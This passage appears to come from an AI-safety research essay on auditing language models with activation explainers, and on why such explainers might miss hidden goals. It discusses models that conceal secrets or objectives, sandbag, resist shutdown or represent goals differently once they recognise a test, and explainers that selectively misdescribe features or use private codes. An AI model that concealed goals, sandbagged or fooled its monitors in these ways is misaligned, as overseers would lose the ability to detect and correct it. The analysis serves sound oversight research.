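This account may also explain why other-word oracles score poorly on neutral replies. All the secret-keeping models play the same game, so their activations may share a trace that represents having a secret word, whatever the word is. An oracle trained on any one of these models could learn to ignore that trace, and would then have trouble telling which of the many things in an activation is the secret.

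A more serious difficulty is that the traces on unrelated text are faint. The base oracle never named the word there and gave it an average probability of at most about 0.14 percent. The push against "leaf" depends on how much g raises the word's probability, so it may be very small. It could still add up over the million or so examples in the standard recipe, and an oracle may respond to the trace more strongly at the start of its training than at the end, but nobody has measured either effect. A direct test would add a fixed "leaf" vector to all of the ordinary Qwen3-8B's activations and train an oracle on the result. No model in that experiment would have been trained to hide the word, so an oracle that failed to report "leaf" would have to have learned to ignore it during its own training.

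Bersia and Gaintseva are cautious about generalizing their results. They studied one base model and five words, and fine-tuned the targets and oracles with the same method. They note that a secret word may not capture the complexity of a backdoor or a concealed goal. Their removals show roughly where in the oracle the effect arises, but not which computation causes it. They regard the two-word test as a minimal check. They suggest varying the oracle's training objective, how activations are fed into the oracle, and the range of concepts present during its training.

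### A goal that is always active

If neglect is the right explanation, it would affect much more than secret words. A city feature is active only on some texts, and training answers tend to mention the city when it is. A goal that a model represents in every conversation would instead be part of g, and an oracle trained on that model would learn to ignore it even if nothing in the model favoured concealment. This would create a transfer gap particularly for a model's most stable goals. The argument applies less to evaluation awareness, because a model's belief that it is being tested varies between conversations.

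An NLA doesn't learn from written answers, apart from its warm start, but its reconstruction loss leads to a similar problem. The last step of the reconstructor is an affine map, meaning that it multiplies its own activation by a learned matrix and adds a learned constant vector b. Its output for the verbalizer's text z is therefore R(z) = r(z) + b, where only r(z) depends on the text. If every activation contains g, the reconstructor can simply include g in the constant, so that b = b′ + g. The remaining error is

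h − R(z) = (u + g) − (r(z) + b′ + g) = u − r(z) − b′

and g has dropped out, whatever the verbalizer wrote. Naming the goal earns nothing, because the reconstructor can supply it unprompted. It also takes up space in an explanation of limited length.

The standard measure of quality wouldn't reveal the omission either. The fraction of variance explained uses the average activation as its baseline, and that average also contains g. In principle, an NLA could explain all of the variance without ever mentioning the goal. (This is slightly too strong, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1, which makes the size of g vary a little from one activation to another.)

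For a component that is present in only a fraction f of the training activations, and is independent of everything else in them, the most that naming it can save is

f · (1 − f) · ‖g‖²

This is the variance that the component contributes, which is zero when f is 0 or 1 and largest when f is one half. The verbalizer therefore gains as little from describing a goal that is active 99 percent of the time as from one that is active 1 percent of the time, even though the former may influence the model's behaviour almost constantly.

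The oracle's loss is worse than the reconstruction loss because it penalises the oracle for reading a constant component into its answers, whereas the reconstruction loss merely doesn't reward the verbalizer for mentioning that component. A verbalizer that already tends to mention the goal could keep doing so, especially since NLA training also penalises it for moving too far from its initial behaviour.

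### Why the hidden objective came through

The audit of the Haiku model seems to contradict all this. The NLA mentioned the objective, generally more often as its training went on, even though the model's features for reward-model biases were active in every conversation with a user.

The contrast is further evidence against the idea that an explainer inherits secrecy from the weights it starts from. The NLA disclosed the objective even though its starting weights had been trained to conceal it, while the same-word oracles started from weights with no such training and failed to name the word. The reconstruction loss can explain only part of the difference, because not penalizing mentions would let existing ones survive but wouldn't make them more frequent. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the difference, because both experiments read activations from about the middle of the network.

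The objective may not have been constant in the NLA's training data. About 95 percent of that data resembled pretraining text, where there is no assistant and the features were presumably inactive most of the time. If they were active in the remaining 5 percent, f · (1 − f) is about 0.05, so naming the objective could have earned a small reward. The reward may have been even smaller, because if the features are active whenever the assistant speaks, the reconstructor might need only a phrase such as "start of the assistant's reply" to supply them. The cooperative word models, by contrast, had trained only on the game, and most of their secrets also left a trace on unrelated text.

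The starting weights may matter more. The Oxford documents had shaped the NLA's weights before its own training began, so the NLA may have drawn the objective from those weights rather than from the activations. The same-word oracles started as the ordinary Qwen3-8B, so only the activations could indicate that "leaf" was the secret word. If so, the audit succeeded because the explainer's weights already contained the answer, and the constant-component argument could still hold for goals that the explainer has to read from activations alone.

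The two results may also be closer than they look. The same-word oracles named their word 35 percent of the time on hints, and we call that a failure because the base oracle named it 94 percent of the time. In the audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted mentions of the objective and measured how often agents won, but they don't report the equivalent comparison, which would be to train an NLA on the original Haiku 3.5 and apply it to the concealing model. If that NLA had mentioned the objective more often than the one they used, the audit would have shown a blind spot too.

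Such a comparison would vary both the starting weights and the training activations, so it would need four explainers, each starting from either the original or the concealing model and trained on activations from either one. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles cover the two cases that start from the original model, and the audit covers one of the others with a different method and a different secret. Nobody appears to have tested all four on the same target.

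In the meantime, an auditor who has an earlier version of the model could train the explainer on that. The base oracle's results show that an explainer trained this way can read a secret the target acquired later, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully. This helps only if the model acquired the goal after the earlier version. A goal that formed during pretraining would already be part of the activations any such explainer trains on.

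## How a model with something to hide could misdescribe only some features

The oracles that missed the word "leaf" had probably learned to ignore it, and they gained nothing by leaving it out. A model that did have something to gain could produce the same pattern, describing city names accurately but its own aims inaccurately. The argument that ordinary accuracy scores wouldn't reveal this pattern predates activation explainers, and it applies whether or not the model has a motive.

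### Two reporters with the same score

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted footage people like best. Some actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the footage looks fine even though the diamond is gone. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information by training another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

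People can supply reliable answers only for simple cases, in which any tampering is obvious from the video. At least two very different reporters would answer correctly in all of those cases. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's state into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator reports which point contains the diamond. The other, the human simulator, takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and reports what a person who saw them would believe.

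Let T(h, q) be the translator's answer to a question q about the internal state h, and S(h, q) the simulator's answer. Wherever people can supply the correct answer y,

T(h, q) = S(h, q) = y

so any loss computed from those answers is the same for both reporters, and so is any accuracy score. They differ only when the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, and the simulator reports that it is on the pedestal. If the people who supply the answers sometimes make mistakes, the simulator even has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistakes.

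Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that would work in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. The simulator is one such failure, but they don't predict that training would produce it. They also find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening.

For an activation explainer, someone who reads the transcript corresponds to the person watching the footage. Researchers train explainers mostly on answers that come from such a reader. The labels of dictionary features summarise passages of text, and the answers about system prompts come from the prompts. The warm start of an NLA is an especially clear case. The verbalizer learns to reproduce Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model is thinking, so at the end of this stage it could do well by simulating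 Opus. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their instructions to Opus suggest answers to it. They mostly used ordinary text for the warm start, partly because it contains no assistant whose thoughts Opus would have to guess.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* distinguishes claims about the input text, claims about what an activation contains, and claims about the model's processing, such as what it plans or intends. The transcript settles only claims about the input text, so an auditor can check little else, despite being mostly interested in the processing.

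The diamond is an easier case than the auditor's in one respect, because whether it is on the pedestal is a fact about the outside world. An auditor wants to know what the AI is "trying" to do, which Christiano and colleagues note they aren't asking. A direct translator could answer the auditor's question only if something in the target's internal state corresponded to a human description of a goal.

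Existing explainers do more than simulate. Oracles have named secret words that no one could have known from the prompt, and adapters trained on poor labels have written better descriptions than those labels. But an explainer could translate only where its training required it and simulate everywhere else. Its errors would then fall mostly on content that no reader could check, which includes most goal-relevant features.

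### A reluctance to discuss certain subjects

An explainer could conceal things out of habit, without an objective or a plan. Developers train models to refuse, deny or deflect when certain subjects come up, and an explainer that starts as a copy of such a model may do the same. The habit would only have to carry over from conversations to prompts that ask what a vector represents.

Some publicly available models already have such habits in conversation. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects that China censors. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave true ones, so they evidently had the relevant knowledge. When asked to judge their own answers, they detected the falsehoods nearly as well as an uncensored model. Fine-tuning them to be honest about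 unrelated matters made them more truthful on the censored subjects, though no method eliminated the false answers. The study tested ordinary answers, not descriptions of activations.

If an explainer had such a habit, a probe on its activations should find the content that its text leaves out. Its errors should also resemble each other, since a habit produces stock phrases. They should become rarer after training that weakens the habit. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, for instance, removing the direction associated with refusals made a model much better at reporting injected concepts. The errors should also depend on the subject, not on what is at stake for the model. An explainer that avoids mentioning shutdown would presumably also misdescribe an activation from a news story about a power station closing.

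We have little evidence on whether the habit carries over to an explainer made from the model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), an oracle could read the user's gender from models that deny knowing it, but the oracle was a copy of the original model, so it had no denial to inherit. Two other explainers did start from weights with a relevant habit. The NLA made from the concealing Haiku model named the hidden objective, and the Qwen3 oracle had lost some of its censorship. The habit was weaker in both cases than one might have feared, but neither experiment measured how much remained.

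### Activations that change when the model recognises a test

An explainer can also mislead an auditor by accurately describing an unrepresentative activation. Suppose a target represents its goal strongly in real use but only faintly when it recognises a test. If all the auditor's activations come from recognised tests, the explanations will omit the goal and still be accurate. They will describe city names as usual, because a model has no reason to represent Paris differently in a test.

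This requires the target to distinguish tests from real use, and requires its representation of the goal, not only its behaviour, to change with that judgment. There is fairly good evidence that models can distinguish the two. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied how much a conversation resembled a test, or steered the model towards or away from believing it was in one, the NLA's readings changed accordingly. A limited search found no experiment showing that the goal's representation changes when a model recognises a test. In the concealing Haiku model, the features for reward-model biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, which is some evidence against such a change.

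The change could happen without concealment. A model that would resist being shut down might represent that aim only when it judges the threat to be real, much as people in a fire drill don't think about which possessions they would save.

An auditor could compare activations from a test with activations from real use on a similar task. The test activations should also contain the model's recognition that it is being tested, which an explainer or a probe might detect. If the auditor then weakens that recognition by steering, the representation of the goal should grow stronger. Auditors can also explain activations recorded during real use, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding assistant. That avoids the problem if the goal comes up in ordinary work, but a wish to avoid being replaced may rarely come up there.

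### An explainer that shares the target's objective

In the most troubling case, the explainer has the target's objective and answers to serve it. This requires much more than a habit. The explainer would have to start from weights that contain the objective, and the objective would have to survive its training as an explainer. When it read a vector, it would have to recognise that the content is relevant to the objective, represent that an accurate description would harm the objective, and write something else. Training would also have to penalise the false descriptions too weakly to remove the behaviour.

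If an explainer is hiding an objective, its errors should depend more on whether a feature matters to that objective than the errors of an explainer that merely avoids a subject. It could correctly describe the news story about the power station, which has no bearing on the objective, and misdescribe the target's representation of its own shutdown. A second explainer, trained from weights without the objective, should disagree with the first on features that matter to the objective and agree elsewhere. Disagreement alone would be weak evidence, because the two might also differ in skill. Probes could help by showing that the information the first explainer left out was present inside it.

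The Haiku audit comes closest to testing this possibility, and in it the explainer revealed the objective. However, that objective was to score highly with reward models, and training rewarded the explainer for descriptions from which another model could rebuild the activation. Even if the objective survived that training, it may have given the explainer little reason to withhold anything, although one of the 52 biases does favour silence about the subject. An objective such as avoiding replacement would conflict more directly with an accurate audit.

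A limited search found no published case of a model deliberately making explanations of selected features fail. The oracles in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* failed selectively, but probably because of how researchers had trained them.

### Bayes' rule with equal pass rates

Suppose that an auditor initially gives a 10 percent probability to the possibility that a model is concealing something, meaning that explanations of its activations will fail on features tied to its aims. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The auditor tests the explainer on harmless features. Honest models pass 95 percent of the time, and so do concealing ones, because a model that hides its aims has no reason to misname cities. By Bayes' rule,

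P(concealing | pass) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.10

The pass rate cancels. It would also cancel at 99.9 percent, so a better score on the same kind of test wouldn't help. Only the ratio between the two pass rates can change the auditor's estimate:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | concealing) / P(pass | honest)

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are concealing something, and that honest models pass a test on goal-relevant features 80 percent of the time, while concealing models pass 30 percent of the time. Then 720 of the 900 honest models and 30 of the 100 concealing ones pass. A model that passes therefore has a 4 percent chance (30/750) of concealing something. Of the 250 models that fail, 70 are concealing something, or 28 percent.

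| Test | Honest models that pass (%) | Concealing models that pass (%) | Probability of concealment after a pass (%) | Probability of concealment after a failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless features | 95 | 95 | 10 | 10 |
| Goal-relevant features | 80 | 30 | 4 | 28 |
| Goal-relevant features, half of the concealing models recognise the test | 80 | 55 | 7 | 20 |
| Goal-relevant features, all of the concealing models recognise the test | 80 | 80 | 10 | 10 |

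The last two rows assume that a concealing model that recognises the test passes as often as an honest one. If every concealing model recognises it, the test is as uninformative as the one on city names, even though its questions are about features tied to the model's goals.

Repeating the test has limited value if the same half of the concealing models recognise every version, because those models will pass as often as honest ones. However many times a model passes, the probability that it is concealing something can't fall below 0.05/(0.05 + 0.90), or about 5.3 percent. Three passes already bring it to 5.5 percent.

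Failing the goal-relevant test also doesn't prove that a model is deceptive. In this example, 180 of the 250 models that fail are honest. They may fail because goal-relevant features can be rare, abstract or hard to put into words. Honest models score 15 points lower on these features than on harmless ones, which is a transfer gap without concealment if the features are otherwise comparable.

The result for harmless features depends on the two pass rates being equal. If hiding something slightly damaged a model's other descriptions, so that concealing models passed 90 percent of the time, a pass would lower the probability that the model is hiding something from 10 to 9.5 percent. To use even this small change, the auditor would need to know how often honest models of the same kind pass, and researchers can't establish that without first knowing which models are honest.

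Accuracy on harmless features is still useful to measure. An explainer that can't describe features for cities probably can't describe features for goals either, so a poor score is a good reason to reject it. A high score shows that the explainer is competent, but it doesn't distinguish an honest model from a concealing one, because both would describe harmless features accurately.

### What the explainer can recognise

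An NLA's verbalizer receives one activation rather than the whole conversation, so it has little information about who will read its answer or what will happen next. Its prompt is also the same for every activation, in training and in an audit, so it can't tell training from an audit by the prompt's wording.

This protection is only partial. The fixed prompt describes the verbalizer as "a meticulous AI researcher conducting an important investigation", which reveals the general situation. Even without knowing the situation, an explainer could fail selectively, because it only needs to recognise the subject, which it must do to describe the vector at all. An activation from an audit may also contain the target's suspicion that it is being tested, and an explainer that can report this suspicion could use it for other purposes. Oracles often receive more context than NLAs, including activations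 from many tokens and a pointed question.

The lack of context therefore gives some protection against an explainer that adapts its answers to the audience, but none against a trained reluctance to discuss certain subjects, since that reluctance depends only on the subject.

### Who controls the training

Researchers, not the target model, train the explainer, and they reward accurate answers, often on hundreds of thousands of examples. Karvonen and colleagues built their oracles from the original model, so what the fine-tuned models had learned did not affect the oracles' weights.

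Some of this separation exists in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they usually start the NLAs for Anthropic's largest models from versions of Claude with little or no reinforcement learning. The explainer's starting weights would then lack any goal that emerges later in reinforcement learning, which removes the first condition for a shared objective, but they would still contain a goal from pretraining.

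Controlling the training helps less against the human simulator. Researchers can reward correct answers only to questions whose answers they know, and the translator and the simulator answer all of those the same way. More examples of the same kind would not favor one over the other. Training can even create a blind spot, as happened with the oracles trained on a word-hiding model.

### What reconstruction rewards

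NLA training has an advantage over training on known answers because the reconstruction loss also applies to activations whose content nobody knows. If part of an activation represents something that a reader of the text couldn't guess, a verbalizer that simulates such a reader will leave it out, and the reconstruction will be less accurate. In principle, training therefore favors the translator over the simulator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use this reasoning to speculate that a verbalizer may report honestly on a dishonest model. The Haiku audit is consistent with this explanation, but they haven't tested it separately.

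How far the advantage extends depends on how much one omission or false statement worsens the reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* measures this by using the NLA's own reconstructor to compare rival descriptions of an activation. The comparison uses the real activation, which a human reader never has, so it should be close to a best case. The NLA's description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat versions of itself with one claim made false only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that isn't clearly better than chance. The false claims were about the content of the conversation, and the experiment didn't test claims about the model's intentions.

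*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found a similar weakness in a public NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. Replacing a specific claim in an explanation with a false one made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2 percent of 1,517 claims. The test is insensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Many of the details also seem to have been missing from the activations, which would mean the verbalizer invented them rather than suppressed them.

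To separate these possibilities, Dingeto built small artificial settings in which the content of every activation is known. In one, a probe recovered certain details 55 to 72 percent of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15 to 26 percent of the time. The information was at least partly available, but training for reconstruction hadn't led the verbalizer to include it in the text. Nothing in this setting gave the verbalizer a reason to hide the details.

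An explanation can also help the reconstructor without being true. In all five standard runs in Dingeto's artificial settings, the two models came to use some false wordings that the reconstruction depended on. These wordings were of little use to a separately trained reconstructor. Dingeto calls them private codes but says the term doesn't imply intention. They may be peculiar to small models and template sentences, since paraphrasing the explanations of larger NLAs has done little harm to reconstruction.

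The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* contains a theoretical counterpart. Rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state may not favour the translator, because a reporter could use that state merely as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations that a human observer would consider possible. Its answers would then depend on the internal state without describing it. So a test has to show that an explanation changes with the activation in the way its words imply, not just that it changes.

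Šekrst and Geld apply a similar point to claims about purpose. For example, an explanation might describe an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model as deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. Replacing the purpose with a false one, such as estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector. A false purpose close to the true one in that space could score almost as well.

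Rewarding reconstruction therefore guards better against leaving out a large, variable part of an activation than against misstating what that part is for. It also gives little protection when a goal is always active, because the reconstructor can supply a constant component without the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating explanations as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this works for ordinary behaviour, where other checks exist, but that researchers know the right answer for a hidden objective only when they planted it themselves.

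## Testing goal-relevant features directly

Researchers have planted many objectives, secrets and habits in models, so they have the known answers needed to measure the transfer gap directly. None of the experiments described so far does this, because none compares goal-relevant features with harmless ones that are otherwise similar.

### Matching the features

For each goal-relevant feature gᵢ, a researcher would choose a benign feature bᵢ from the same layer that is active about as often, is about as abstract and has an equally good label. If c is 1 for a correct description and 0 for a wrong one, the transfer gap over n pairs is

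gap = (1/n) · Σ [c(bᵢ) − c(gᵢ)]

Layer and frequency are easy to match, but abstraction is harder because it has no standard measure. People who don't know the study's purpose could rate it.

Differences in label quality can by themselves produce a gap in measured accuracy. Suppose an explainer describes 80 percent of features correctly in both groups, but 90 percent of the benign labels are right and only 70 percent of the goal-relevant ones. A judge who compares descriptions with labels will then give scores of about 72 and 56 percent, a 16-point gap even though the explainer is equally accurate on both groups. Planting the goals avoids this problem for the goal-relevant features, since the researchers know what they planted. For the benign features, they could use a test that doesn't depend on labels, such as the hit rate of Pepper and colleagues.

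The scoring can create a false gap too. Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No", and if that tendency is stronger for questions about a model's intentions than for questions about cities, accuracy will be lower on the intention questions even when the oracle has read both equally well. Bauer and colleagues recommend AUC for yes-or-no questions, partly because it also depends less on the prompt's wording.

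An auditor would still want to know the gap in explanation accuracy between harmless and goal-relevant features when they aren't matched for rarity and abstractness. If goal-relevant features are usually rare and abstract, their explanations will be less reliable whatever the cause, and matching only helps to identify the cause.

### A bound from learning theory

Machine-learning theorists have studied a more general version of this problem, in which a classifier learns from one population and has to work on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then serves a new user. To apply their result here, treat an explainer as a rule h that receives a vector and a proposed description and decides whether the description is true. Let H be the set of rules that training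 could produce. Then for every h in H,

ε_g(h) ≤ ε_b(h) + ½d + λ

where ε_b and ε_g are the rule's error rates on benign and goal-relevant features. The divergence d measures how differently the two populations can make rules disagree:

d = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of | P_b(h ≠ h′) − P_g(h ≠ h′) |

It runs from 0 to 2. The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error, ε_b + ε_g, that any single rule in H achieves.

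The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h\*. On goal-relevant features, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_g(h) ≤ ε_g(h\*) + P_g(h ≠ h\*). By the definition of d, their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on goal-relevant features than on benign ones. On benign features, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_b(h) + ε_b(h\*). Adding these up gives the bound. With a benign error of 10 percent, a d of 0.2 and a λ of 5 percent, the error on goal-relevant features is at most 25 percent.

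Concealment by the target model increases λ. Suppose the model has come to represent its resistance to being shut down in much the same way as polite disagreement. Rules that correctly recognise polite disagreement will then mistake the resistance for it, and rules that catch the resistance will also flag harmless conversations, so no rule in H does well on both. The explainer's score on city names would be the same whether λ was 5 percent or 60 percent, so benign data can't be used to detect the increase. Measuring λ requires an error rate on goal-relevant features, and one can't compute that rate without the right answers for those features.

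If the explainer itself misreports goals, an honest rule may still exist, so λ can be small. But if H contains both the honest rule and one that gives the opposite answer only on goal-relevant features, d is 2, because the two rules disagree on every goal-relevant feature and no benign ones. The bound then allows an error rate of 100 percent. Restricting H to simpler rules lowers d, but it can also raise λ, because it leaves fewer rules that might do well on both populations.

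Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate this kind of divergence without knowing the right answers, by training a classifier to tell the two populations apart. An auditor would still need a sample of goal-relevant vectors, and someone would first have to identify them. The estimate also needs an allowance for sampling error. For a linear classifier on activations of 4,096 numbers, with a million vectors from each population, their formula puts this allowance at about 1.4, which is larger than the maximum possible error rate of 1. The bound therefore helps show which measurements are missing, but it won't give an auditor a usable number.

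### How many features a test needs

If an explainer makes no errors on n randomly chosen features, the 95 percent upper limit on its error rate is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an explainer made no errors on 60 goal-relevant features, the 95 percent upper bound on its error rate would be about 5 percent. With no errors on 300, the bound would be about 1 percent. One error in 60 would raise it to nearly 8 percent. Existing explainers are far from perfect, so this calculation is suitable only for a lenient test, such as whether a description is grossly misleading.

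To compare two groups of features, the number needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The constants give the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. Telling 76 percent from 60 percent takes about 130 features in each group, and telling 76 from 71 takes about 1,200. If one dictionary feature in a hundred is goal-relevant, as in the earlier calculation about pooled scores, researchers would have to sort through about 13,000 features to find 130.

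These numbers hold only if the results are independent, which they won't be if many features come from the same model. With ten features per model and a correlation of 0.3 between results from one model, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 130 features become about 480. The number of distinct goals soon matters more than the number of features. AuditBench has 14 hidden behaviours. By the same reasoning, an explainer that identified all 14 could still fail on up to 19 percent of the behaviours an auditor should worry about, assuming the 14 are a random sample of them.

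### From one planted behaviour to another

Several groups have trained explainers on some planted behaviours and tested them on others. These explainers describe a whole model's behaviour instead of labelling individual features, but the question is still whether accuracy transfers.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes a copy describe what its fine-tuning changed. In one set, each copy had a hidden topic, such as a comparison of language models to star basketball players, that it brought up only when a message began with a certain code. In another set, each copy had learned to write news stories about a single event, and the adapter had to recover the headline. A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 100 copies that the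 adapter hadn't trained on. The scores for Qwen3-4B were as follows.

| Adapter | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter is nearly perfect on the behaviour it was trained for and close to useless on the other, although both behaviours are harmless and nobody trained the copies to deny anything. The adapters were always asked the question from their own training, which may explain some of the drop. But if the topic adapter could read a copy trained on stories about a dragon boat race, it should at least have mentioned boats. Changing only the trigger, from a code to an invisible character, barely lowered the score (4.66). The adapter can therefore handle a new version of a familiar behaviour, so a test of transfer has to hold back whole kinds of behaviour rather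 than just new examples of the same kind.

Goel and colleagues also tried to train adapters to name the code itself, but the adapters failed on all 100 test copies for each of five models. Evidently, a model can respond to a condition that it can't be trained in this way to report. This is relevant to any goal that a model pursues only in certain circumstances.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Llama-3.3-70B and a much wider range of behaviours, such as playing down fire risks, mentioning tidal pools for no reason, and introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They also added a second stage of training that rewards accurate reports over invented ones. An AI agent with their adapter identified the hidden behaviour of AuditBench models 59 percent of the time, even though the adapter had not trained on those models, which had been fine-tuned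 not to confess. They report 44 percent for the best other white-box tool and 53 percent for the next-best tool of any kind. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 percent for their best black-box tool, so the adapter's lead over black-box methods may be as small as one point.

This is good evidence that broad training on planted behaviours can transfer to others, including concealed ones, but the transfer is incomplete. In experiments with the smaller Qwen3-14B, training on seven categories of behaviour instead of one raised the rate of correct reports from 20.5 to 64.4 percent on new models with behaviours from the trained categories. On AuditBench, the rate rose only from 1.9 to 10.0 percent and stopped improving after five categories. The final rates differ by more than 50 points, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the AuditBench models differ in their behaviours, in how they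 learned them and in their training against confession.

In the same study, Shenoy and colleagues trained eight adapters, each on seven of their eight categories. The rate of correct reports on misaligned AuditBench models was 25.6 percent when the training included models that play benign roles, such as a safety-focused medical expert, and 40.5 percent when it did not. The researchers suspect that so many examples of helpful behaviour taught the adapter not to expect harmful behaviour. Only one of the eight adapters left out the benign roles, and results vary between training runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If it is real, harmless training data can not only fail to prepare an explainer for goals but also teach it that harmless answers are usually right.

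The adapters also have trouble with underlying objectives. On the Llama copy of the model that exploits reward models, the adapter reported 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 for the model without it, but it never mentioned the objective of scoring well with reward models. By contrast, the NLA in the Haiku audit helped agents name the objective but not find more of the behaviours. When Shenoy and colleagues tested models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher, a procedure that summarised the adapter's answers identified the compliance 57.8 percent of the time, but none of the answers mentioned the cipher.

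### Models trained harder to conceal

The AuditBench results suggest that stronger concealment training makes white-box tools, which look inside a model, less useful. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3 percent of the time with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had been trained to imitate answers that don't confess. They succeeded only 22.2 percent of the time with models that had learned from demonstrations and whose training also penalised confessions. For this harder group, Sheshadri and colleagues found that 9 of 12 tools lowered the agent's success rate compared with conversation alone, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points. Across all models whose training penalised confessions, white-box tools lowered the rate by between three and four points on average.

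These figures measure how well an agent uses a tool, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurate the explanations were. On one model opposed to AI regulation, the agent identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE, compared with 1 of 16 without it, and in 14 of 16 with an Activation Oracle. But on a model that cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected results, the agents asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour, even though the SAE surfaced features about competitive programming. Noisy tools also led agents to pursue false leads. A measurement of the transfer gap should therefore score the explanations before any agent interprets them.

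### A test for selective failure

A test that could reveal selective failure would start with four groups of models. Researchers would plant goals in half of them and harmless dispositions in the rest, such as a preference for short sentences, matched for how often they affect the model's answers. Within each half, they would train some of the models to deny what they had learned. If A is the explainer's accuracy, the quantity of interest is

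(A_harmless − A_goal) with concealment training − (A_harmless − A_goal) without it

The second difference measures how much harder goals are to describe when nobody has trained the model to hide them. The first also includes any effect that concealment has specifically on describing goals, so subtracting the second from the first isolates that effect. If training a model to deny a preference for short sentences lowers accuracy as much as training it to deny a goal, the result is zero, and denial lowers the explainer's accuracy in general.

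Estimating a difference between differences takes more data than estimating a single difference. If accuracy is 76 percent in three of the groups and 60 percent for the concealed goals, the researchers would need about 240 cases in each group to detect the gap. If accuracy for the concealed goals fell to 30 percent, they would need only about 28. A realistic first test could therefore rule out a severe selective failure but would probably miss a moderate one.

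The models also need counterparts without a planted disposition, to measure how often the explainer reports a goal that isn't there. Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that deliberately underperform on tests, from an auditing game in which every earlier detection method had failed. The adapter reported some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0 percent of its answers about these models, but also in 15.8 percent of its answers about AuditBench models that don't deliberately underperform. If one model in ten deliberately underperformed, one such report would raise the probability that a given model does so from 10 percent to only about 19 percent.

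Each target model should then be tested with the four explainers proposed earlier, which start from either the original or the concealing model and train on activations from either one. A fifth explainer, trained on a model with a different goal, would show whether a blind spot is specific to one goal. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* used other-word oracles for a similar comparison.

Finally, researchers would compare what a probe can decode with what the explainer reports. Suppose (with invented numbers) that probes can decode 90 percent of the harmless dispositions and 70 percent of the goals, and that the explainer correctly reports 72 and 28 percent, all of them decodable. The explainer then reports 80 percent of the decodable dispositions but only 40 percent of the decodable goals. If it reported decodable goals at the 80 percent rate, it would report 56 percent of all the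 goals. Of the 44-point gap between 72 and 28 percent, 16 points therefore arise because goals are harder to decode from the activations, and the other 28 because the explainer reports a smaller share of the goals that can be decoded.

The probes must not simply recognise each fine-tuned model by an incidental trace, as those in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* may have done. Researchers could guard against this by planting each goal in several models by different methods, then testing the probe only on models it wasn't trained on. They would also have to choose the layer, the question and the length of the explainer's training using only harmless features, as an auditor looking for an unknown goal would have to.

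Different causes of failure should produce different patterns in such a test.

| Where the explanations fail | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| On goals that probes can't decode either | The activations don't hold the goal in a simple form |
| On decodable goals, with every explainer, whether or not the target conceals | The explainers never learned to give this kind of answer |
| Only with explainers trained on the target's own activations | A blind spot for something that is always present |
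| Only with explainers that start from the concealing model's weights | An inherited habit or objective |
| With every explainer, but only for goals the target learned to deny | The target represents denied goals in a form that explainers misread |

A target that recognised the test and represented its goal differently there could still escape all of these comparisons.

### From planted goals to goals that nobody planted

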